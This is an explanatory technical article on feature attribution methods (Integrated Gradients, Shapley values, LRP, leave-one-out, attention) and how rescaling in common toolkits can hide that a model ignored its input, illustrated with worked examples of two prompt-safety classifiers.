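# How normalized attribution scores can hide that a model ignored its inputs

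## Attribution scores and the totals they are made to reach

Attribution methods are used to explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a passage) an attribution score, which is a number for its share in the output. Most readers see the scores as a saliency map, which overlays the input with colours that are darker where the score is higher. Developers use these maps to find out why a model went wrong, and users may want them as a way to see where an answer came from.

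Suppose a language model receives a question and a short document, and a saliency map covers the document. If the document names the capital of an invented country, the model must have taken its answer from the document. If the document names Paris as the capital of France, the model would have answered "Paris" even if the document had been a cooking recipe. The two maps can look the same, with the name of the capital dark and everything else pale. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a real example of the Paris case, in which a model answers "Paris" whether the document supports the answer or is irrelevant.

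Many attribution methods force the scores to add up to a fixed total, and software often rescales them before displaying them. An input that barely mattered can then be coloured as strongly as one that decided the answer. This makes it unclear whether the output depended on the input at all, which matters because people read the scores as evidence that a model used its prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, name two uses for scores over the passages of a prompt: improving the prompt, and spotting unexpected dependencies such as prompt injection, where text planted in the input steers the model.

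### What a score compares

The output must be a single number, f(x) for the input x. A language model computes a raw number, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it could write next, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The analyst picks one token and attributes its logit, its probability p, or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The choice of unit matters because equal changes in probability can be very different changes in log-odds. A rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the choice of output first in a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attribution scores.

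Crediting part of an input with an effect requires imagining the input without that part. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to blaming a cause, which involves considering what would have happened without it. A network with a fixed number of input slots cannot leave one empty, so something neutral has to fill it. The neutral input used for this is called the baseline, written x′. For images, it is often a black picture. For text, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution for language models, lists embeddings set to zero (an embedding is the vector that represents a token inside the model), padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text.

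Two quantities follow from the baseline. The base value is the model's output on it, f(x′), which owes nothing to the real input. The total effect is what remains, f(x) − f(x′), in raw units such as log-odds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote the pattern that additive methods share as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the score of part i, and φ₀ is the base value. In their own method the base value is the model's average output when none of the features is known. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, do something similar with baselines drawn at random from the data, so that the scores add up to the output minus the mean output over those baselines.

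Since φ₀ is separate from the scores, every score in this family is a comparison with the baseline, and a different baseline gives a different comparison. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where two baselines give different but correct scores. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (explained below) gives each feature a score of 1/2. With (1, 0), it gives x₂ the full score of 1 because x₁ already has its final value.

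Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to pick a baseline on which the model's output is close to zero. The reader can then ignore the base value and treat the scores as a division of the output itself. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a near-zero score. A black picture probably does get a near-zero score for "fireboat". But a language model asked for the capital of France already answers "Paris" when the document is replaced with a blank. The base value is therefore large, and a map of the document leaves it out.

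A no-input control tests directly what the model does without the input. It is a run with the input, or the part in question, removed altogether. Unlike a baseline run, it does not need anything to replace the removed part, although for text the two can be the same. Trinh and colleagues include such a control in their tests. They measure a model's accuracy on questions with the full context and again with no context, and the difference is the gain from the context.

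### Six ways to compute the scores

The cheapest method multiplies each input value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input. For text, the xᵢ are the coordinates of the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. A gradient describes the function only very close to the input, which is a weakness of this method. Sarpong and Commey use the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at x = 1. The gradient there is 0.034, so a feature responsible for the whole rise gets a score of 0.034.

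Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs this by collecting gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the same curve it returns 0.993. In practice a program approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the total effect, and taking more steps if the scores do not.

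Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. The method adds the parts one at a time, notes how much the output moves when part i arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. With d parts this comes to

φᵢ = Σ_S (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that lack part i. The number of sets doubles with each extra part, so practical versions sample. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is the best-known family of them. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can split the same total quite differently. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole effect of 1 to x₁, the number that limits the result. Shapley values give each a half. Sundararajan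 and colleagues, who devised the example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output f(x), call it relevance, and divide it among the neurons one layer down, then divide each neuron's portion again, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, a neuron k with relevance R_k passes it on in proportion to what each neuron i fed into it during the forward run:

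Rᵢ = Σ_k (aᵢw_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk) × R_k

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and w_ik the weight of its connection to k. Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that the total survive each step, and leave room for many rules that meet it.

Ablation means removing or replacing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. In its leave-one-out form, each part goes missing once:

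φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Leave-one-out scoring needs no gradients, but it needs a run of the model for every part of the prompt. Long prompts can therefore require many runs, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few are enough to approximate all the scores. A related approach, ContextCite, deletes random combinations of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results.

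Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes anyway. At each position, an attention head mixes information from other tokens, and the weight on token j sets how much of the mixture comes from there:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here sⱼ measures how well token j matches the head's query at that position. Many people read the weights as attribution scores, but Bau Lab's page warns that the weights describe a single layer and do not track how information travels from the input to the output. The softmax in the formula also makes a head's weights sum to 1, and that total often goes to an attention sink, a token that adds almost nothing to the head's output.

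### Where the totals come from

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the total effect, f(x) − f(x′). Writers on Shapley values call this efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee's "local accuracy" is the same equation with the base value moved to the other side. If the real input moves the output by 0.2, the raw scores sum to 0.2, so their sum still shows the size of the effect.

LRP's conservation rule keeps the sum of the scores the same at every layer. The sum starts as f(x), so the input scores also add up to f(x), with no separate term for the base value. Bach and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with V inputs and a constant term b. One sensible LRP rule gives each input its own contribution plus b/V, an equal share of the constant, even though the constant doesn't depend on the input.

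The literature often conflates the two requirements. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define completeness as a sum equal to either the output or the output minus the baseline's. Sarpong and Commey first set LRP's total at f(x), then group it with methods whose scores sum to the difference. The two totals are equal when the baseline's output is zero. Bach and colleagues want each pixel's contribution relative to the state where f = 0, at which their classifier is most uncertain. LRP therefore also compares the output with a reference, which is zero. A reader who wants to know what the document added to "Paris" needs to compare with the output without the document, which may be far from zero.

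Attention weights sum to one because the model divides by their total. With other methods, someone normalizes the scores afterwards by dividing each one by the sum or the maximum of all the scores, which preserves only their relative sizes. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), the raw scores sum to the similarity that a model computes between a sentence and an image. The next step sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to one. This suits a comparison with where people look, but the similarity can no longer be recovered from the scores. Dividing by the maximum instead makes the strongest score equal to one. For display, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* normalizes its LRP maps of tissue images to lie between −1 and 1.

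| Method | Sum of the raw scores | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | No fixed total in general | None |
| Integrated Gradients | f(x) − f(x′) | Completeness |
| Shapley values | f(x) − base value | Completeness, or efficiency |
| LRP | f(x) | Conservation |
| Leave-one-out ablation | No fixed total | None |
| Attention weights | 1 for each head and position | Softmax |
| Any method, divided by the sum of its scores | 1 | Rescaling |

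Gradient times input scores do not generally sum to f(x), but they do in networks that use ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) and have no constant terms. In these networks, a common form of LRP reduces to gradient times input.

An attribution percentage means little without its denominator. Sundararajan and colleagues report that, in one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. These are fractions of the model's output, whereas the percentages in *XU-RS* (2026) are fractions of the attribution itself. *XU-RS* attributes a measure of a language model's uncertainty to the words of a case description and tracks one eight-token clue. The clue gets 2.07% of the attribution magnitude when the denominator is the full text and 22.97% when it is the case description alone. With another baseline, which matches the input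 in most places and so gives those places zero attribution, the figure is 52.59%. *XU-RS* cautions that this last figure reflects a different attribution task, not better recovery of the clue.

Researchers can also base a decision directly on these shares. Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution can separate what a model read from what it already knew. They converted the scores from two methods into fractions of their total, and counted a passage as evidence from the context if its fraction was larger than an equal share. Unless all the fractions are equal, at least one passage will exceed that threshold, however small the raw scores were.

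### Leaning on the prior and ignoring the input

An output is prior-driven when it comes mainly from what the model learned in training. It is input-insensitive when changing or removing the input, or a named part of it, hardly affects the output. The terms are easy to confuse because both can describe the same output, such as the answer "Paris" to a question about France's capital when the document supplied is irrelevant.

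An answer can be mostly prior-driven even when the model is sensitive to the document. Suppose the log-odds of "Paris" are 5 with no document and 6 with one that supports the answer. The answer is prior-driven, because five-sixths of the output was there before the document was added. (The fraction depends on the unit; zero log-odds means an even chance.) Now suppose the document instead states that the capital has moved to Lyon, and the log-odds of "Paris" fall to −2. This drop shows that the model was sensitive to the document all along.

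Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, distinguish a model's ability to give the official language of Austria from memory from its ability to adapt when the prompt asks it to pretend that the language is Tagalog. They measure how far a context shifts the model's whole distribution of answers towards a target, because the top answer can stay the same while its probability changes. An earlier measure, the persuasion score from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), expresses the change in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A score of 0 nats means that the context did not change the distribution.

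Insensitivity to one passage is weaker evidence that a model ignored its input than insensitivity to the whole document. Trinh and colleagues point out that a supporting passage can score near zero because the model already has the fact in its weights. It can also score near zero because another passage repeats the fact. Removing either passage alone then changes nothing, even though the answer may depend entirely on the document. Removing both at once distinguishes these cases.

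## What is lost when scores are rescaled: a worked example

Suppose two classifiers screen prompts for a language model. Both label the same three-token prompt "harmful" with log-odds of 4.02, a probability of 0.982. An analyst computes each classifier's attribution scores in log-odds, using a blank prompt as the baseline.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 4.00 (probability 0.982) | −0.98 (probability 0.273) |
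| Raw scores | 0.012, 0.006, 0.002 | 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Total effect | 0.02 | 5.00 |
| Output | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Normalized shares | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% |

Model A labels even the blank prompt harmful, whereas Model B would not. In Model A, the three tokens raise the probability only from 0.9820 to 0.9824. A saliency map of the shares is the same for both models, but if the tokens' effects are additive, deleting the first token lowers Model B's probability to 0.735 and leaves Model A's at 0.982.

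Both sets of raw scores satisfy completeness. Model A's add up to 4.02 − 4.00, and Model B's to 4.02 − (−0.98), which is 250 times as much. Anyone who adds up the raw scores can see this. The difference disappears only when the analyst divides by the sum, because multiplying every score by the same positive number c changes nothing:

cφᵢ / Σⱼ cφⱼ = φᵢ / Σⱼ φⱼ

An analyst who has kept the total effect can easily reverse the rescaling. Multiplying a 60 percent share by the total effect of 0.02 gives the original score of 0.012, and subtracting the total effect from the output gives the base value. Printing the output and the total effect next to the map would therefore let readers recover everything the division removed.

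### What each rescaling removes

Dividing by the sum is one of several common rescalings. Applied to the two classifiers, they give:

| Rescaling | Model A | Model B | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | the same | Magnitude, and the sign of the total |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | the same | Magnitude |
| Divide by the largest absolute value | 1, 0.50, 0.17 | the same | Magnitude |
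| Divide by the vector norm | 0.88, 0.44, 0.15 | the same | Magnitude |
| Min-max | 1, 0.40, 0 | the same | Magnitude, sign and the zero point |
| Softmax | 0.335, 0.333, 0.332 | 0.77, 0.17, 0.06 | Sign and the zero point |
| Clip the top 2%, then divide | 1, 0.50, 0.17 | the same | Magnitude, and differences among the highest scores |

Dividing by the plain sum works badly when the scores have mixed signs. Scores of 3.0 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so the shares are 3,000% and −2,900%. Scores of −3 and 1 sum to −2, so the shares are 150% and −50%, and the token that lowered the output gets a positive share. Dividing by the sum of absolute values, the largest absolute value or the vector norm (the square root of the sum of squares) avoids both problems. These three methods keep the sign of each score unless the software takes absolute values first. Many displays do this, which makes a word that lowered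 the log-odds look the same as one that raised them.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the lowest score always becomes 0 and the highest 1. Model B's third token becomes 0, though it multiplied the odds of "harmful" by 1.65. With scores of 3, 0 and −4, the token that had no effect gets 0.57, more than half of full colour. (Min-max scaling also figures in a dispute over what maps of randomized networks prove.)

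A moved zero point matters most when someone applies a fixed threshold. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, generated time series in which exactly one of three features mattered at each step. They counted an input as important if its normalized score was above 0.5. By that rule, Integrated Gradients marked 87% of the inputs as important, while their own method marked 32%. The correct share was one third. Yet Integrated Gradients ranked the inputs almost as well as their method, scoring 0.91 against 0.93 on a standard measure of ranking where 1 is perfect. This pattern would be expected if rescaling had lifted unimportant inputs above the threshold, but scores that were bunched together could also produce it.

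Softmax is the only rescaling in the table that separates the two classifiers. It preserves the differences between scores, and Model A's differences are so small that its shares come out nearly equal. But subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the shares. Subtracting 2 from each of Model B's scores of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 gives 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5, which have the same softmax even though their sum is −1 instead of 5.

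Clipping stops a few extreme values from making the rest of a map invisible. Usually, the software finds the highest scores that together make up, say, 2% of the total, gives them all full colour and scales the rest to match. With three tokens, this gives the same result as dividing by the maximum. In a picture of 10,000 pixels where one pixel scores 50 and the rest score 1, the strong pixel holds only 0.5% of the total, so clipping gives every pixel full colour.

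### When there is almost nothing to rescale

Raw scores contain errors, from sampling or from rounding inside the computer. Write a score as φᵢ = t·uᵢ + eᵢ, where t is the true total effect, uᵢ the true share of part i, and eᵢ the error. The displayed share is then

(t·uᵢ + eᵢ) / (t + Σⱼ eⱼ)

When t is large, this is close to uᵢ. As t approaches zero, it approaches eᵢ/Σⱼ eⱼ, which depends only on the errors. Suppose the method underestimates the first token by 0.01 and overestimates the third by 0.01. Model B's shares barely change, to 59.8%, 30.0% and 10.2%. Model A's shares become 10%, 30% and 60%, which reverses the correct order, and a reader cannot tell this from the map.

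Rounding error alone can produce high scores in a normalized attribution map. A 32-bit floating-point number just above 4 can change only in steps of about 0.0000005. If a model ignores its prompt completely, the results of runs with different tokens deleted may still differ by a step or two. Dividing by the largest difference turns differences of two steps, one step and zero into scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.

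The developers of Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, once guarded against this. Their plotting code skipped the scaling when the scale factor was below 0.00001, so a map of near-zero scores stayed almost white. andreimargeloiu (2020), in *Why not scale values when attribution values smaller than 1e-5?*, objected that this made the library hard to use on networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which have very small gradients, in this case down to about 0.000001 after smoothing. The code issued a warning, but it did not appear in the user's notebook, and the user spent hours finding out why the map was white. A contributor explained that the check was meant to keep magnified noise or floating-point error from misleading anyone, but agreed that scaling with a warning was cleaner.

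Captum now scales such maps anyway and warns that the results may be misleading. Only a map whose scores are all exactly zero stays blank. Model A wouldn't trigger the warning, because its largest score, 0.012, is 1,200 times the threshold. A fixed threshold can't work for every unit, since 0.012 is a tiny change in log-odds but could be a large gradient for a single pixel.

Sampling noise is a bigger concern for methods that score a prompt by the text a model writes in reply. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from a prompt, generates a new reply, and measures how similar its wording is to the reply to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity of the replies with the token present, minus the average with it absent. The averages omit the Shapley weights, so the raw scores need not sum to any particular total. The algorithm's last step normalizes the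 scores "to ensure comparability across different inputs and models".

Normalizing makes the scores comparable in proportion, but it also removes the difference in size between Model A's scores and Model B's. If a model ignores its prompt and always gives the same reply, every similarity is 1 and every raw score is 0. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even a model that ignores its prompt would give slightly different replies from run to run. Its raw scores would then consist of that variation, and normalizing them would produce ordinary-looking token importances.

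Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method, TokenSHAP, by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, and checking whether those words got lower scores than the original ones. The mean gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked the language model Llama 3 to rate the tokens, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise. The test also checks only whether real words outrank inserted ones, so a model that barely reacted to any of them could still pass.

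### A small total does not prove neglect

There are at least four ways to wrongly conclude from a total effect near zero that the model ignored its input.

The effects of different words can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives a blank prompt log-odds of −2 for "harmful", adds 3 for the word "bomb" and subtracts 3 for the word "bath". A request for a bath bomb recipe also gets −2, so the total effect is zero. But the classifier depends heavily on both words. Without "bath", the log-odds rise to 1 and the probability of "harmful" rises from 0.12 to 0.73. This dependence is visible in the sum of the absolute scores, which is 6.

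Leave-one-out scores miss redundant tokens, just as they miss repeated passages. Suppose a classifier's score starts at −0.98 and rises by 5 if at least one of two alarming words appears, and the prompt contains both. The total effect is 5, but both leave-one-out scores are 0, and so is the sum of their absolute values. Each word's Shapley value is 2.5. Because leave-one-out scores do not add up to the total effect, the analyst has to measure it in a separate run.

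The baseline may give the same output as the input. With f(x) = (x − 1)², a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 both give 1. Integrated Gradients assigns x a score of 0, even though f depends only on x, because the output falls from 1 to 0 in the first half of the path and rises back to 1 in the second. A safety classifier could behave like this if it flagged a row of padding tokens as harmful because the row looked strange. Models A and B might be the same model, measured once with padding as the baseline and once with a polite greeting.

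A saturated probability can hide a large change in log-odds. If a prompt moves a classifier's log-odds from 4.02 to 9.02, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.9999. The total effect is 0.018 in probability but 5 in log-odds, the same 5 as for Model B. This change can matter if an attacker later adds text that lowers the log-odds by 6. The classifier at 9.02 still gives a probability of 0.95, while one at 4.02 drops to 0.12 and lets the prompt through.

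In log-odds (or, for the last row, the function's own units), the cases look like this:

| Case | Base value | Total effect | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model B | −0.98 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| "Bath" against "bomb" | −2.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Two redundant words, leave-one-out | −0.98 | 5.00 | 0 |
| (x − 1)², Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect distinguishes Model A from Model B, and the sum of absolute scores distinguishes Model A from the bath bomb classifier. The base value also shows what the model would have done anyway, which for Model A is to flag the prompt. In the last row, all the numbers are consistent with a model that ignores its input, and only trying another baseline or another input reveals that the model depends on it.

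A large sum of absolute scores is weaker evidence that the model used its inputs than a large total effect is, at least with Integrated Gradients. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that the saturated stretches of the path, where the output barely changes, contribute disproportionately to the scores. Over such a stretch, the contributions of all the inputs must add up to almost nothing, but individual inputs can still receive sizeable positive and negative amounts, which may inflate the sum of absolute scores. Miglani and colleagues proposed a variant that mainly uses the unsaturated stretches. On ImageNet classifiers, it matched the models' behaviour better than the standard method and was less sensitive to noise.

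### What the toolkits do by default

The software largely determines whether a reader sees any of these numbers. For images, Captum adds up the colour channels, takes absolute values, clips the top 2% and scales the rest to a maximum of 1. Its time-series plots also use absolute values, clipping and scaling. Neither shows a colour bar unless the user asks for one, and the bar would only run from 0 to 1. If the three tokens were pixels, Models A and B would produce identical pictures.

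Captum's text display clips scores to the range −1 to 1 instead of rescaling them, then colours each word by the result. Given the raw scores, it would leave all of Model A's tokens white, while two of Model B's would be solid green and the third half as strong. The colours would distinguish the two classifiers but hide the difference between scores of 3.0 and 1.5, both of which are clipped to 1.

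Users who follow the official example will not see that separation. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on a model that finds answers in a text, divides the scores by their vector norm and shows the sum of the rescaled scores in a column headed "Attribution Score". The values are 1.43 for the start of the answer and 2.00 for its end. Models A and B would both get 1.47. When all the scores are positive, this number measures only how evenly they are spread, from 1 if a single token has the entire score to √n if n tokens have equal scores. The tutorial also computes how far the raw scores are from satisfying completeness, but does not display that figure. An example for TextAttack, a toolkit for testing language models with altered text, also divides the scores by their norm.

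Captum's newer plots for language models are more informative because they show the raw scores. The heat map for individual output tokens scales its colours to the largest absolute score, keeps zero white, and prints each raw score in its cell to four decimal places, so the two classifiers would have the same colours but visibly different numbers. The plot for a whole reply draws the raw scores as bars against a numbered axis. Neither plot shows the base value, and Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* doesn't list it among the contents of the result object, which include the scores, the tokens and the output probabilities. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, users can calculate the base value by subtracting the sum of the scores from the model's output, as long as both are in the same units. Otherwise they need to run the model on the baseline input themselves.

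Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate text, normalizes by default. For gradient methods, it first reduces each token's scores, one per embedding coordinate, to the length of the vector they form. Two coordinates with scores of 3 and −3 sum to 0, but their vector has a length of about 4.2. Taking the length removes the sign and breaks completeness, because the plain sums, not the lengths, add up to the total effect. Inseq then scales the results so that the scores for each generated token sum to one. According to the documentation, this lets the user see the relative importance of the inputs at every step.

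By default, Inseq normalizes scores across the source text and the text generated so far together. Its display code, adapted from the SHAP library's text plot, then scales the colours to the largest score shown. The display can also include extra rows beneath the map, such as the probability of each generated token, but that probability is for the output on the real input and would be 0.982 for both Model A and Model B.

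Tools for layer-wise relevance propagation also rescale scores. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* describes a default that applies min-max scaling to each map, using the map's own minimum and maximum, and a separate option that treats positive and negative values symmetrically. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* follows relevance through the layers of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and divides each layer by its own largest absolute value before plotting. The plot can therefore show which token has the most relevance in each layer, but not whether a token's relevance grows or shrinks from one layer to the next.

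### Why people rescale anyway

Rescaling makes patterns visible. On a colour scale made for Model B, Model A's map looks blank, so a developer who wants to know which token mattered most to Model A has to rescale it. The Captum user with very small gradients had this problem. The gradients were small because of how the networks had been trained, and the user wanted to study their pattern.

Some questions are also about proportions from the start. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* asks where people look in a picture while they listen to a sentence. A person who hears "the boy will eat" tends to look at the cake before anyone mentions it. The study measured the difference between the target object's normalized attribution and the average for the other objects, over 18 pictures. Before the object was named, a verb like "eat" raised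 that difference by 0.23 to 0.32 compared with a verb like "move", depending on the model. The study could reasonably discard the total, because a viewer who looks more at one object has to look less at the others. Researchers use the same arithmetic to divide credit for an answer between text and images, but they have less reason to assume a fixed total.

Attribution maps can make patterns visible without giving every input the same maximum. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) points out that when each map has its own scale, a picture full of bananas and a picture with none can have similar maps for "banana". It proposes setting the scale from the attribution values of a large set of natural images, so that a feature can light up a whole picture or none of it. If Models A and B shared a scale that ran up to 3.0, Model A's strongest token would get 0.4% of full colour.

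## What completeness and conservation prove, and what they do not

A model that returns 4 for every input ignores its input, which makes it a useful test for attribution methods. Integrated Gradients gives every part of the input a score of zero, because the gradient is zero at every point on the path. Shapley values are also zero, because the output is 4 whichever parts are present. These scores are right, and they satisfy completeness because they sum to the total effect, which is the output minus the base value, or 4 − 4 = 0.

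Conservation leads somewhere else. Write the same model as

f(x) = 0·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 4

where the 4 is a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of its input. Conservation requires the two inputs' scores to sum to 4. If LRP spreads the bias equally over the inputs, as Bach and colleagues did for their linear classifier, each input gets 2 although neither matters. If the bias absorbs its own part instead, both inputs correctly get zero, but they no longer sum to the output.

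Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that every method faces this choice. Their proof uses sensitivity, the requirement that an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero. For a constant function, sensitivity makes every score zero, but conservation makes the scores sum to the constant, so they can both hold only if the constant is zero. Comparing with a baseline removes the conflict because the constant cancels in f(x) − f(x′). Giving the bias a separate entry also removes the conflict.

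### Where LRP puts the bias

Many networks add a bias at every neuron, and LRP has to handle each one when it propagates relevance back to the input. For example, f(x) = 0.015x₁ + 0.005x₂ + 4 outputs 4.02 at the input (1, 1). Setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 0.02, as with the classifier that flagged even a blank prompt.

The ε-rule, a common version of LRP, follows the basic rule but keeps the division stable by moving the denominator (the sum of the inputs' contributions) away from zero by a small number ε. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule without a bias in the denominator, so the rule divides all of the neuron's relevance among the inputs, including the part that came from the bias. If the denominator includes the bias, that part stays with the bias.

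| Treatment of the bias | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Normalized shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias keeps its part | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 75%, 25% |
| Inputs divide it equally | 2.015 | 2.005 | 4.02 | 50.1%, 49.9% |
| Inputs divide it in proportion, ε near 0 | 3.015 | 1.005 | 4.02 | 75%, 25% |
| Inputs divide it in proportion, ε = 0.02 | 1.5075 | 0.5025 | 2.01 | 75%, 25% |

The score of x₁ is 201 times as large in the third row as in the first, only because of how relevance is accounted for. In the last row, ε is as large as the inputs' combined contribution, so half the relevance is lost. Under conservation, therefore, even the raw scores may not show the size of the effect.

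In a transformer, an attention head multiplies attention weights by values, which are vectors carrying each token's content, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, assigns half the relevance to the weights and half to the values. Another version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all of it to the values.

The softmax that produces the weights also behaves as if it had a bias. If the scores sᵢ that go into it are all zero, it still returns equal positive weights. You and colleagues call this a structural bias, because the weights then reflect a default and not evidence from the input. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the softmax with the rule

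R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × (R(αᵢ) − αᵢ Σ_k R(α_k))

where αᵢ is the weight on token i. If every sᵢ is zero, so is every R(sᵢ), and whatever relevance had reached the weights drops out of the total. You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance, but this one does not do so in general. The half that went through the values still reaches the tokens. If the tokens have similar values, they get similar scores, even where removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

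### LRP compared with leave-one-out

Conservation can hold exactly even when the split among inputs depends on how the function is programmed. You et al. show this with the function x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. AttnLRP's rule for products gives each of the two factors half of the product's score. If the program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), then x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Both programs compute the same function, and both sets of scores sum to 24.

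With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each input 8 in either case. Leave-one-out gives each input 24, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. These scores sum to 72, three times the output, yet each correctly measures the effect of removing that input.

To see whether the order of multiplication matters in a trained model, You and colleagues built two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks shared their weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. They had no softmax, which would have made the output depend on the order too. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave identical scores for both networks. AttnLRP's scores for one network correlated with its scores for the other at only 0.79, where 1 means a perfect linear match. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out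 was close to zero, at 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other. Integrated Gradients correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so scores that do not depend on the implementation can still disagree with the effect of deletion.

The main comparison used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive, with single sentences from SST and longer reviews from IMDB. For leave-one-out, You et al. masked one token at a time and measured the change in the logit. They also deleted tokens cumulatively, once starting from the lowest score and once from the highest. A large gap between the two runs means the scores separate the tokens that matter from those that don't.

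| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout (attention weights multiplied across layers) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

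On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. then switched off AttnLRP's softmax step in selected layers and found that most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. On IMDB, the two versions performed almost equally.

However, disagreement with leave-one-out does not prove that LRP is wrong. On IMDB, both versions of LRP had about twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is a poor standard for long texts because it misses redundant words, and a long review may repeat its verdict.

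The comparison also does not measure the size of the effect. You et al. scaled every map to sum to one, and positive scaling does not change a correlation anyway. An LRP map whose raw scores were all 201 times too large, as in the example above, would get a perfect correlation. If they divided by the plain sum, they would also have reversed the signs of any map with a negative sum, which might explain some of the low figures for Integrated Gradients.

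### One number too few

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) trace part of the difficulty to saliency maps having too few numbers to describe even a linear model. A linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters (D weights and one bias), while a saliency map has only D values.

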